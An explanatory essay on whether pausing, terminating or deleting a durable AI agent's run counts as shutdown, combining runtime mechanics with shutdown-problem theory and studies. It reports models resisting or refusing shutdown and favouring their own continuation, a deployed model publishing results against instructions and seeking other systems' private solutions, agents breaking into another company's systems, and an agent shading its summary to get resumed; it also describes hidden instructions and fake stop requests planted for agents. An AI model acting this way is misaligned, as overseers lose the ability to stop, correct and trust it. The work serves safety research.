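Workflow Pause, unlike immediate termination, still lets the worker report the provider's reply and the server record it in the history. If the payment attempt fails, the server doesn't retry it during the pause. The operator can then read the history or ask the provider whether the payment went through. An operator who wants to end the purchase should terminate the run while it is still paused, because unpausing would allow any pending retry to start.

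If the operator cancels, the workflow code receives the cancellation request while the payment is still in progress. The developer might have written cleanup code that emails the supplier and requests a refund from the provider. That code should first wait for the outcome of the payment, because the provider might refuse to refund a payment it hasn't processed yet.

If the operator terminates the run, it closes and the server makes no further attempts at the payment step. The worker may still receive the provider's confirmation, but the history will show the payment step with no result. The operator has to contact the provider and the supplier.

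If the operator resets the run to the completion of its first workflow task, the old run ends in the same way, with its payment still under way. The new run starts comparing offers immediately. Unless the developer has corrected the agent's instructions, the agent may choose the same supplier again. It could then pay twice, because the idempotency key that Temporal suggests depends on the run, and a reset creates a new run.

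| Command | Workflow code | Payment already under way | What stays on the server | What continues the purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workflow Pause | Receives no new tasks | Continues, and the server records the result | The open run and its history | Unpausing the run |
| Activity Pause on the payment | Keeps running | Continues unless it sends heartbeats | The open run, with no lasting record of the pause | Unpausing or resetting the activity |
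| Cancel | Can clean up or ignore the request | Normally continues unless it sends heartbeats | The history, until the retention period ends after closing | The code itself if it ignores the request, or a reset |
| Terminate | Cannot react | Continues, but the history lacks the result | The history, until the retention period ends | A reset or a new run |
| Reset | Starts again in a new run from the reset point | Continues, but the new run lacks the result | The old history, until its retention period ends, and the new run | The reset itself |
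| Delete | Cannot react | Continues, but no history remains | Nothing, apart from any archived or exported copies | A new run |

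## The case that a resumable pause is enough

One view of what counts as a shutdown is that a pause is enough, because the agent takes no new steps until a person allows it to. Someone who has just noticed a mistake may not need to close the run permanently, as Temporal can, or delete everything LangGraph would need to continue it, as an operator can.

### What the operator gains

Suppose the purchasing agent has just sent its payment request when the operator notices the wrong supplier. In Temporal, pausing or terminating the run prevents further steps but doesn't recall the request. However, only a paused run's history can still record the provider's reply, which shows the operator whether the money has gone.

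A pause also preserves evidence. An investigator would want to see the offers the agent compared and the model's recorded answers. While a run is open, the runtime keeps whatever it has stored about it, whereas Temporal may delete a terminated run's history within days. This advantage is fairly small, since a careful operator can save a copy before terminating the run.

An agent may be stopped after it has placed an order, when the supplier may already be packing it. If the run is terminated, a person has to find out what the agent promised and to whom. A paused run can complete or undo the transaction once someone has corrected the mistake. But the pause can't last too long, because Temporal's timers keep running and the supplier may not wait.

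The best argument for pausing is probably that false alarms cost less. Suppose letting a bad run continue costs $4,000, wrongly pausing a good run costs $20 in delay, and wrongly terminating one costs $400 in repeated work. If *p* is the probability that the run is bad, stopping it makes sense when *p* × 4,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) times the cost of a mistaken stop. The threshold for *p* is about 0.5% for a pause and 9% for a termination. An operator who can only terminate should therefore wait for much stronger evidence, and a bad run may send a payment in the meantime. The comparison assumes that nobody later resumes a bad run by mistake.

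OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions during a long session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. If the monitor had terminated sessions, the user could have lost hours of work to each false alarm.

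People may not use a stop control even when a false alarm would do little harm, though. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Pressing the button required no permission and was generally safe, so something other than the consequences of a false alarm must have held people back.

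### Interruption in the theory of learning agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), the best-known theoretical work on interrupting agents, also assumes that they continue afterwards. It studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner wanted the boxes brought in, but the interruptions taught the robot to avoid that work. A more capable agent might learn to disable its shutdown button.

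Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, where a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. It then returns to its own policy. At each step *t*, the probability of following the interruption policy is

*θₜ* × *I*

where *I* reflects whether the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed the button, and *θₜ* is an upper limit that rises towards 1 over time. The limit starts lower because an agent that is always interrupted at the same place might never learn what lies beyond it. This means that early in training, pressing the button sometimes has no effect.

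Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the best one for a world without further interruptions. This definition concerns how well the agent acts after an interruption, so it only makes sense if the agent continues.

Whether an algorithm meets the definition depends on how it learns from a forced action. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of each action in each state. It updates an estimate using the reward just received and the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes that action. If a person forces the robot back inside, Q-learning still estimates the value of being outside as if the robot could go on to carry a box. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the agent keeps exploring.

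Sarsa, a similar algorithm, updates using the next action the agent actually takes, including a forced one, so each interruption lowers the value it estimates for the state where it happened. Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with two courses of action. One earns a reward of 0.9 per step and is never interrupted, while the other earns 1 per step but leads through a state where the operator may interrupt. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the first course is worth 1.8 and the second is worth 2 without interruptions. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the second is worth no more than 1.75, so an agent that counts interruptions avoids that state. Orseau and Armstrong solve this with a small change called Safe Sarsa, which replaces the forced action in the update with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

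They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run such an agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the framework to several agents learning at once.

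None of this transfers directly to the purchasing agent. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether their approach works for policy search, which adjusts a policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists one such method, policy gradient, as not safely interruptible without modification. Developers commonly train language models with policy gradient methods. A model running in LangGraph or Temporal also doesn't usually learn during the run, so its response to a pause depends on its earlier training and the text in its context.

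Pausing a durable run looks more like a case that "Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) leaves for future work, in which an agent knows in advance that it will be interrupted at 2 a.m. for an hour. The researchers would want the agent to accept the interruption and prepare its current tasks for it. They thought this might need a completely different solution.

### The value of resumption

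A simple calculation shows why an agent might accept a pause more readily than a termination. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the purchasing agent chooses whatever gives the best chance of finishing the purchase, which is worth *V* = 100, and nothing else has any value. If the operator pauses it, the probability that someone resumes it is 0.9, and the delay leaves 95% of the value. Accepting the pause is then worth

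0.9 × 0.95 × 100 = 85.5

Accepting termination is worth 0 and continuing undisturbed is worth 100. The agent would gain 14.5 by avoiding the pause and 100 by avoiding termination.

The difference matters most if resisting is risky. Suppose a failed attempt to avoid the stop leads to permanent termination. An agent already facing termination has nothing to lose, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile, whereas an agent facing a pause would need a chance of success above 85.5%.

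Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the usual case for expecting agents to preserve themselves overlooks other goals they may have, such as respecting people's preferences. If the purchasing agent values complying with the operator at 20, accepting the pause is worth 105.5 to it, compared with 100 for continuing and 20 for accepting termination. A fairly weak disposition to comply would therefore be enough for the agent to accept a pause, but it would have to value compliance at more than 100 to accept termination.

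The main objection is that the agent now benefits from influencing whether it is resumed. Each percentage point it adds to the probability of resumption is worth 0.95, and making resumption certain would add 9.5. The agent might write the manager a reassuring summary that leaves out its doubts about the supplier. If termination were final, there would be no such decision to influence.

A smaller incentive to resist may not be enough either. Thorstad restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can affect whether someone presses a shutdown button. Under Thornley's assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects without the press to the one it expects after it. The size of the preference makes no difference, so 100 against 85.5 has the same effect as 100 against 0. One assumption is that the agent cares only about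 what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button, which might not be true of an agent that values compliance. Formal criteria for shutdown usually require that the agent not interfere at all.

The 0.9 probability of resumption is also hard to defend in the cases that matter most. It may be realistic for routine maintenance and false alarms, but an operator who has caught an agent misbehaving should be much less willing to resume it, and a capable agent could presumably work this out. If the probability falls to 0.2, the pause is worth 19 to the agent, which then has almost as much reason to resist it as to resist termination.

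### How models respond to a stop

These calculations describe an idealized agent, and language models may not behave like one. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models respond to an order to stop mid-task. They cut off records of agents at work partway through, inserted a shutdown request, and asked each model to respond. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from the trusted operator.

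The records came from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, two collections of programming and command-line tasks, and from SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions with coding agents. The study included 63,000 tests, using 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six versions of the request, and ten positions. The table shows the percentage of responses that did not comply. Its last column comes from a smaller set of runs in which the models had no way to check the request.

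| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench 2, no signature check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

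Most models therefore stopped nearly every time they could check who was asking. On SWE-chat, however, 60.8% of the responses that did not comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

The reasons models gave for not complying offer some support for pausing. Biyani and colleagues had another model classify these reasons. In 25.8% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model put the task first, and in 8.0% it described the task as nearly finished. Together, these two reasons account for about a quarter of non-compliant responses on each of the other collections. A promise that the work would continue later should weaken both. Non-compliance was also lowest in all three collections when the request announced that the task had been cancelled, which leaves nothing to finish.

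Promising to resume the run would still leave other reasons for non-compliance. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 38.6% of non-compliant responses, and the promise wouldn't make it look more genuine. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in about half. Biyani and colleagues also acknowledge that the stated reasons may not be the actual causes.

*ShutdownMod* doesn't compare a pause with a termination. In the main tests, the model is always told to stop or that its task is cancelled, and it is never promised that it will continue. Adding a version with that promise would test the claim about incentives fairly directly. It would still miss the objection about influence, because the tests begin when the request arrives, so a model that talked its operator out of ever sending one would count as fully compliant.

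In one of their smaller experiments, Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks, and gave the agents no way to check the source. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15. This is a different reason to favor pausing, because if outsiders can trick an agent into stopping, a stop that the operator can reverse does less damage.

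Earlier experiments suggest that clear instructions can greatly reduce resistance to shutdown. Thorstad reviews a study by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers instructed the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

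Thorstad also cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, in which clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three models. With those instructions, the models complied even when the researchers told them that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This is some evidence that operators don't need to promise resumption, but because every model complied, the test can't show whether the promise would help in harder cases.

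A benchmark of hypothetical upgrades gives weak evidence in the other direction. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement, with identical performance figures. The researchers counted how often a model advised keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and was above 40% for most models. It fell when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the model itself and rose when it described the two as competitors. Continuity therefore seems to affect the answers, but advice given in an assigned role is only indirect evidence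 of how an agent would respond to an actual stop.

It is also unclear what such results show about a model's motives. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two other studies of self-preservation and finds that they cannot distinguish whether models are strategically trying to stay active or following simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger. If the models are following simpler patterns, the wording of a stop notice may matter more than whether the stop is final.

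### Pausing to make repairs

A pause can also give people time to fix what went wrong. Perez describes how Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model in June 2026, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and the company couldn't sort its users by nationality. The government pointed to a known way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier to block it and restored access in stages, making the model available worldwide again on 1 July.

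OpenAI voluntarily paused an internal deployment after finding behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. It had given some employees access to a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model published results in a public code repository although its user had told it to post them only to the company's Slack. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve.

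During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added the monitor that can pause a session, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. Employees therefore got back a different model from the one OpenAI had withdrawn. If a colleague unpauses the purchasing agent without changing anything, it is still about to pay the wrong supplier. The pause helps only if somebody corrects the saved choice or the program before the agent resumes.

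Before restoring limited internal access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. On 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is the company's own assessment, and it covers only that deployment. That month, according to Perez, hundreds of OpenAI agents in an internal test with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, and OpenAI needed another four days to trace it to its own agents.

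## The case that the run must end for good

A paused run keeps its goal, its plan and its place in the queue. If an operator pauses the purchasing agent because it chose the wrong supplier, the saved state still names that supplier and lists the payment as the next step. One call to resume the run would start the payment, and the caller may not know why the operator paused it. LangGraph's library has no way to mark a stop as deliberate. Temporal records a reason for a pause, but a colleague clearing a backlog of unfinished purchases could unpause the run without reading it.

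The risk also grows with time. If there is a 2% chance each week that someone resumes the purchase by mistake, the chance that it happens within a year is about 65%. People can restart a terminated run too, but they have to build a new run from the old one, which is harder to do by accident.

The earlier comparison of false alarms favoured pausing because it left this risk out. Its costs were $4,000 for a bad run, $20 for a mistaken pause and $400 for a mistaken termination. If *p* is again the probability that the run is bad, and *m* is the probability that someone later resumes a bad run by mistake, terminating is cheaper than pausing when

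*p* × *m* × 4,000 > (1 − *p*) × 380

If *m* is 5%, the operator should terminate only when *p* is above about 66%. If *m* is 65%, the threshold falls to about 13%. Once the operator has confirmed that the supplier is wrong, *p* is 1, and terminating is cheaper however small *m* is. (This treats a bad run as worthless, which is too harsh if someone can simply correct the supplier's name in the saved state.)

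### What pressing the button should do

Most formal work on shutdown addresses a different worry, that a capable agent would resist it. But proving anything about shutdown requires a model of it, and these models can be applied to a saved checkpoint that a timer will resume on Monday.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, model an agent that maximizes a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a score. The agent acts once, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts once more. If they haven't pressed it, the agent maximizes a normal utility function, *U*ₙ, which might reward completing the purchase. If they have, it maximizes a shutdown utility function, *U*ₛ, which gives a high score for shutting down and a low one for anything else. The researchers want the combined function to meet five requirements:

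1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes *U*ₙ.

Nayebi (2026) still uses these five requirements to define corrigibility, which roughly means an agent's willingness to accept correction.

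The scores are hard to balance. If the purchase is worth 100 to the agent and shutting down is worth 60, the agent gains by keeping the operator away from the button. If shutting down is worth 140, the agent gains by misbehaving until the operator presses the button. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction to the shutdown score that makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not the operator presses the button. The agent then won't give up any utility just to change the probability of a press.

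They show that this correction still fails. In one example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, it expects 10, because the correction compensates it for the press as if the coin had landed heads. Such an agent has an incentive to cause its own shutdown whenever it gets bad news.

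A failure more relevant to durable runtimes concerns the fourth requirement. Before anyone presses the button, the corrected agent won't give up even a tiny amount of utility to make sure that the programs it sets up will also obey the button. A wake-up timer is arguably such a program. If the purchasing agent sets one on Thursday and the operator stops the agent on Friday, the agent obeys, but the timer still starts an agent with the same goal on Monday. With the corrected utility function, the first agent would have had no reason to take even one extra step on Thursday to make the timer respond to a stop.

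Whether the agent met the first requirement depends on what counts as shutting down. The model assumes that the programmers can specify which final actions count, which Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. The model also ends after the agent's second action, so nothing in it can wake the agent. In their simplest example of a shutdown, an agent that runs on a single computer and has barely interacted with the outside world shuts down by "suspending itself to disk" and then turning off the power. This is close to saving a LangGraph checkpoint and killing the process, and somebody could load the saved state again.

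### Whether the agent can act again

Other definitions exclude a later restart. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. In his model, a press leads to a terminal node, after which the agent makes no more choices. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) considers defining an agent's death as entering a state it can never leave. The checkpoint with the timer meets neither definition, because the agent will make choices again on Monday. A checkpoint without a timer also fails both if anyone can resume it.

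A possible restart also weakens the reasons for expecting an agent to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Being switched off is worth 0. The paper proves that if the human always makes the choice that is better for her, waiting is never worse than the other options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the human's decision then gives it information it lacks.

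Suppose the purchasing agent believes that its payment will gain the company $1,000 with probability 0.9 and lose it $4,000 with probability 0.1. Paying at once is worth $500 on average. Waiting is worth $900, because the operator blocks the bad payments, so the agent gains $400 by leaving the switch alone. The game has no restarts, but it is easy to add one. If someone who doesn't know why the operator stopped the agent resumes it with probability *r*, and it then makes the payment, waiting is worth

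900 − 400*r*

At *r* = 0.5, the agent gains only $200 by waiting. At *r* = 1, every payment the operator blocks goes through later, so the agent gains nothing by waiting and the operator's switch is useless to the company.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because a toddler can't judge the driving and the choice would be little evidence of whether the car is driving well. A colleague who resumes the purchase without knowing its history is in a similar position. The result also depends on the agent having no source of information about the human's wishes except the human herself. If it has other sources, the agent may prefer to disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a serious limit on how far uncertainty can make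 an agent defer to people.

A pause creates a stranger problem for Thornley's own solution. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible "life" of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. Such an agent would prefer a twenty-step life that leaves more money in the user's account to one that leaves less. But it wouldn't sacrifice anything to make a twenty-step life more likely than a ten-step one, so it would have no reason to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that this holds almost regardless of what else the agent wants, and he and his coauthors have tested the training method on simple agents with good results.

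Suppose the purchase takes twenty steps whether or not the operator pauses it after the tenth, but the pause makes the company miss a discount. Thornley counts each state-action pair as one timestep. A suspended agent takes no actions, so the pause seems not to change the length of the agent's life. The agent may then prefer the uninterrupted life and go to some trouble to avoid the pause. If the operator instead terminates the run after the tenth step, the agent's life is ten steps long, and the agent has no preference between that life and the twenty-step one.

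An agent trained this way might therefore accept termination but resist a pause, the opposite of what the earlier calculation about the value of resumption suggested. If the weekend counted as extra timesteps, the agent would be neutral about the pause too. This is only one way to apply Thornley's definition, since he isn't writing about paused agents. A developer who relied on such training would still need to decide which stops count as the end of the agent's life.

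### Whether the stop leaves people safe

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask for more than an agent that stops. In their model, a system has shut down only if its subagents have too. If the purchasing agent's child workflows keep emailing suppliers, it is still running by this definition. They set three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent and its subagents shut down whenever the human requests it.
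- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she can expect a better result from stopping than from continuing. The agent has to ensure this, so it can't deceive her to avoid a stop.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down must not leave the human worse off, on average, than a neutral level.

Without the last condition, an agent could make itself indispensable, so that even an attentive person would never want to stop it. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions doesn't harm the human on average.

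The suspended agent can meet these conditions on Friday evening and still cause trouble when it resumes on Monday. Carey and Everitt mostly consider a single shutdown request, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. That holds for a suspended agent only until it resumes. They suggest treating a longer interaction as a series of shutdown problems, one for each step. In this model, the agent faces a new problem when the timer fires, and Friday's request doesn't automatically carry over to it.

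Vigilance may not help either, because it depends on what the person knows. If a colleague sees a tidy purchase and no note about the supplier, letting it continue may look like the better choice, and a colleague who did so would count as vigilant. The proof covers the average result over all purchases that look like this one, and some may still go to the wrong supplier.

But caution can also count against termination. Suppose the agent has placed an order that the company can cancel for free until Monday. If the operator terminates the run on Friday and nobody cancels the order, the company may have to pay for goods it doesn't want. Carey and Everitt give the more serious example of a system that runs an electricity network, which may be dangerous to simply switch off. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it has begun constructing a building. Dropping the controls of its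 heavy machinery could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down could require parts of the agent to stay active for days. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the shutdown problem as the problem of making agents that people can turn off safely.

### Three answers for the same checkpoint

Whether a stop counts as a shutdown therefore depends on whether a shutdown requires an idle process, no further action by the run, or no later harm from the stop.

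| State of the purchasing agent | Is the process idle? | Has the run taken its last action? | Is later harm ruled out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paused, with a timer set for Monday | Yes, until Monday | No | No, it may pay the wrong supplier |
| Paused, with no timer | Yes | Only if nobody resumes it | No, for the same reason |
| Terminated during the payment | Not until the worker finishes | No, the payment may still go through | No, the money may already be on its way |
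| Terminated before the payment, with an order outstanding | Yes | Yes | Only if someone withdraws the order |

Defining shutdown as idleness looks too weak for durable runtimes. An agent that waits over the weekend for its manager's approval would count as shut down, although nobody has tried to stop it. A paused run can also meet this definition when a run that someone terminates during a payment does not.

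No stop command can rule out all later harm, because some of that harm depends on what the agent did earlier and on what people do afterwards. For instance, the supplier may already have packed the goods. Ruling out all later harm is a sensible goal for the whole procedure, including the cleanup.

The definition based on further action best fits the case for termination, and a timer that wakes the run clearly violates it. But this definition may be stricter than some stops need. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. An operator has reason to prevent an agent from acting again after catching it paying the wrong people, but not when pausing it for a software update.

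### Four acts that people call shutdown

In a durable runtime, however, "terminated" is a status on a record. The agent's program and instructions still exist, and its history is kept for a time, so Temporal's reset can build a new run from a terminated one. The formal models contain no such stored copy. Thornley mentions that an agent might resist shutdown by copying itself to new servers, but a durable runtime normally keeps a copy of the agent's state without any action by the agent.

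The status still matters, because the runtime won't continue that run by itself. But ending a run is only one of four acts that people may mean by "shutting an agent down".

| Act | What it prevents | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending the run | Further steps scheduled for that run | Saved state, access tokens, and programs that can start a new run |
| Deleting its state | Continuing from where the agent stopped | Work already in progress, and the possibility of giving the agent the same task again |
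| Revoking its credentials | New requests that need those credentials | Payments the provider has already accepted, and a run that can continue if someone issues new credentials |
| Removing its triggers | Automatic restarts by timers, schedules or queued approvals | Any run in progress, and restarts by hand |

An operator who performs only one of these acts may not stop the agent for good. If they only end the run, an approval on Monday may start a new one. If they only delete the state, a schedule may start the purchase again from the beginning, with no record of the supplier that caused the trouble. If they only revoke the payment token, the agent can still resume on Monday and look for another way to pay when the provider refuses its request. If they only remove the timer, an agent that is already working will continue.

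The four acts may also fall to different people. An operator might be able to end the run, while a security team controls the tokens and another department owns the program that schedules purchases. Perez writes that many actors generally share control over AI agents, so a stop at one point may leave activity running elsewhere. An operator who reports that the agent is "shut down" should therefore say which acts are complete, and a colleague who hears this should ask about the rest.

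The order matters too. Removing the triggers while the run is paused prevents it from starting again before the operator decides what to do. Revoking the credentials immediately is safest if the operator no longer trusts the agent, but it can also block the cleanup, because the agent can't request a refund without a payment token or withdraw its order without access to email. If the developer wrote fixed cleanup steps that the company trusts, it makes sense to let them finish before revoking access. Otherwise a person should do the cleanup with separate credentials.

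### Deletion and the loss of evidence

Deleting the state is the hardest of these acts to reverse, and it is most useful when the state itself is dangerous. Suppose a supplier hid instructions in its offer telling the agent to choose that supplier and ignore the others. Once the agent has read the offer, the instructions are part of its saved conversation, and every run that continues from a later checkpoint will contain them. Correcting the supplier's name wouldn't remove them. The state may also contain passwords or personal data that the company shouldn't keep.

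But the saved conversation is also the evidence. If the company deletes it too early, it may be unable to tell whether the agent chose the wrong supplier because of hidden instructions, a careless request from an employee or a mistake by the model. The next agent given the task could then make the same choice for the same reason.

The law may not settle what to keep. In a survey of forty AI governance instruments, Perez found none that fully specified what people must preserve when they stop a system. A reasonable compromise is to copy the state to a restricted archive that the runtime can't read, and then delete it from the runtime. This lets an investigator examine the offers while preventing a colleague from restarting the purchase with one call.

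Someone with access to the archive could load the state back, so this makes a restart harder but not impossible. For an ordinary mistake such as the wrong supplier, deleting the archive probably adds too little protection to justify losing the evidence. If the state contains hidden instructions or stolen passwords, the company has a stronger reason to delete the archive as well, once the investigators have finished with it.

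## The case that a stop counts only when nothing can still act

An operator could end the purchasing agent's run, delete its state, revoke its credentials and remove its triggers, and the $4,000 could still go to the wrong supplier. The agent may have sent the payment request a second earlier, or queued an instruction for another program to pay. "Paused" and "terminated" are statuses of the run, and by then the payment no longer depends on the run.

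A third view is therefore that an agent has stopped only when nothing it started can still have an effect outside the runtime, such as sending an email, moving money or changing another system. Saved state can remain, provided it can't lead to a new effect.

### What an operator expects from a stop

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested how far the stop controls of six agent frameworks meet this standard. The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author, an independent researcher in London. He plans to make the code public on acceptance, so the paper had apparently not passed peer review when it appeared. He got the same results in at least three separate environments, but all the measurements are his own.

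Khan begins with what he calls the barrier contract, four rules an operator would expect a stop to follow. They apply to gated effects, the ones the controls are supposed to hold back.

1. While a run waits for approval, none of its gated effects happens.
2. An effect that a person has rejected never happens.
3. Each effect happens at most once, even if the run stops and continues.
4. Once the caller learns that a run was cancelled or timed out, no further effect of that run arrives.

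An effect happens at its commit point, after which the tool can't undo it by itself. For a payment, this is the request that captures the money. An agent breaks the contract if it makes a payment after a cancellation, but not if it only keeps computing.

No vendor promises these rules in a formal specification. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from documentation, such as LangChain's description of an interrupt as a way to "pause graph execution". He therefore calls a failure a mismatch between expectation and behaviour, and leaves the maintainers to decide whether it is a bug. This seems fair, because a manager who rejects a payment presumably believes it hasn't happened, whatever the documentation says about parallel branches.

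### Effects during an approval pause

The main tests use no language model. Each is a very small program whose steps are ordinary functions, and an "effect" is a line that a function writes to a log. The log shows when and how often each effect happened. Khan decided before each test what would count as a violation, so every test has a yes-or-no result. The tests show what a framework allows, but not how often it causes trouble.

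| Framework | Version | Effect in a parallel branch during an approval pause? | Effect after cancellation? | Effect after a timeout? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph (Python) | 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | 0.14.23 | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 1.10.0 | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.17.7 | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
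| CrewAI | 1.15.1 | Has no approval step before an action | Yes | Yes, but the caller learns of the timeout only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks that offer approval before an action let an effect through during the pause. Khan calls this a sibling leak. Suppose the purchasing agent asks its manager to approve the payment and, in parallel, emails the supplier to confirm the order. In LangGraph, these two actions are nodes in the same superstep. The `interrupt()` stops the payment node, but the email node finishes before LangGraph returns control to the program that passes the question to the manager. The supplier therefore has the confirmation even if the manager rejects the payment.

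A quicker manager wouldn't help. Khan varied the length of the pause from zero to two seconds, and the effect arrived during the pause in all 100 LangGraph runs.

He also generated 1,000 random LangGraph programs, each with one approval step and up to three effects. All 577 effects due in the same superstep as the approval step happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in a later superstep happened during the pause, nor did any of the 363 effects after the approval step on its own branch. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the leak by placing every consequential action after the approval, though this is harder when a model decides which tools to call together.

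To see how often models do this, Khan ran three tasks 100 times each with four models. He counted the runs in which a model requested a consequential action together with a harmless one, such as a lookup, and passed those requests to a real LangGraph program. Models made such combined requests in 215 of the 1,200 runs (133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek), and the consequential action took place during the pause in all 215.

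That figure overstates the danger for a carefully built agent. The three tasks were the ones most likely to produce combined requests, and the test program let the consequential action run alongside the approval step instead of waiting for it. If the payment needed its own approval, it would wait, and only the lookup would go ahead. The more realistic danger is that an agent requests two consequential actions at once, such as the payment and the confirmation email, and only one of them requires approval.

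Models sometimes seem to request two or more consequential actions in one batch of tool calls. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that other researchers wrote, Khan recorded 71 batches that included a consequential action, none of which also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined consequential actions in 9 of its 52 batches, and Claude never did. When Khan chose tasks that needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

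Khan calls the leak latent, meaning that it is severe but rarely triggered in ordinary use. He found thirteen public reports of related failures from users, and none describes an effect that arrived while a person was still deciding. (Some users may never have noticed.)

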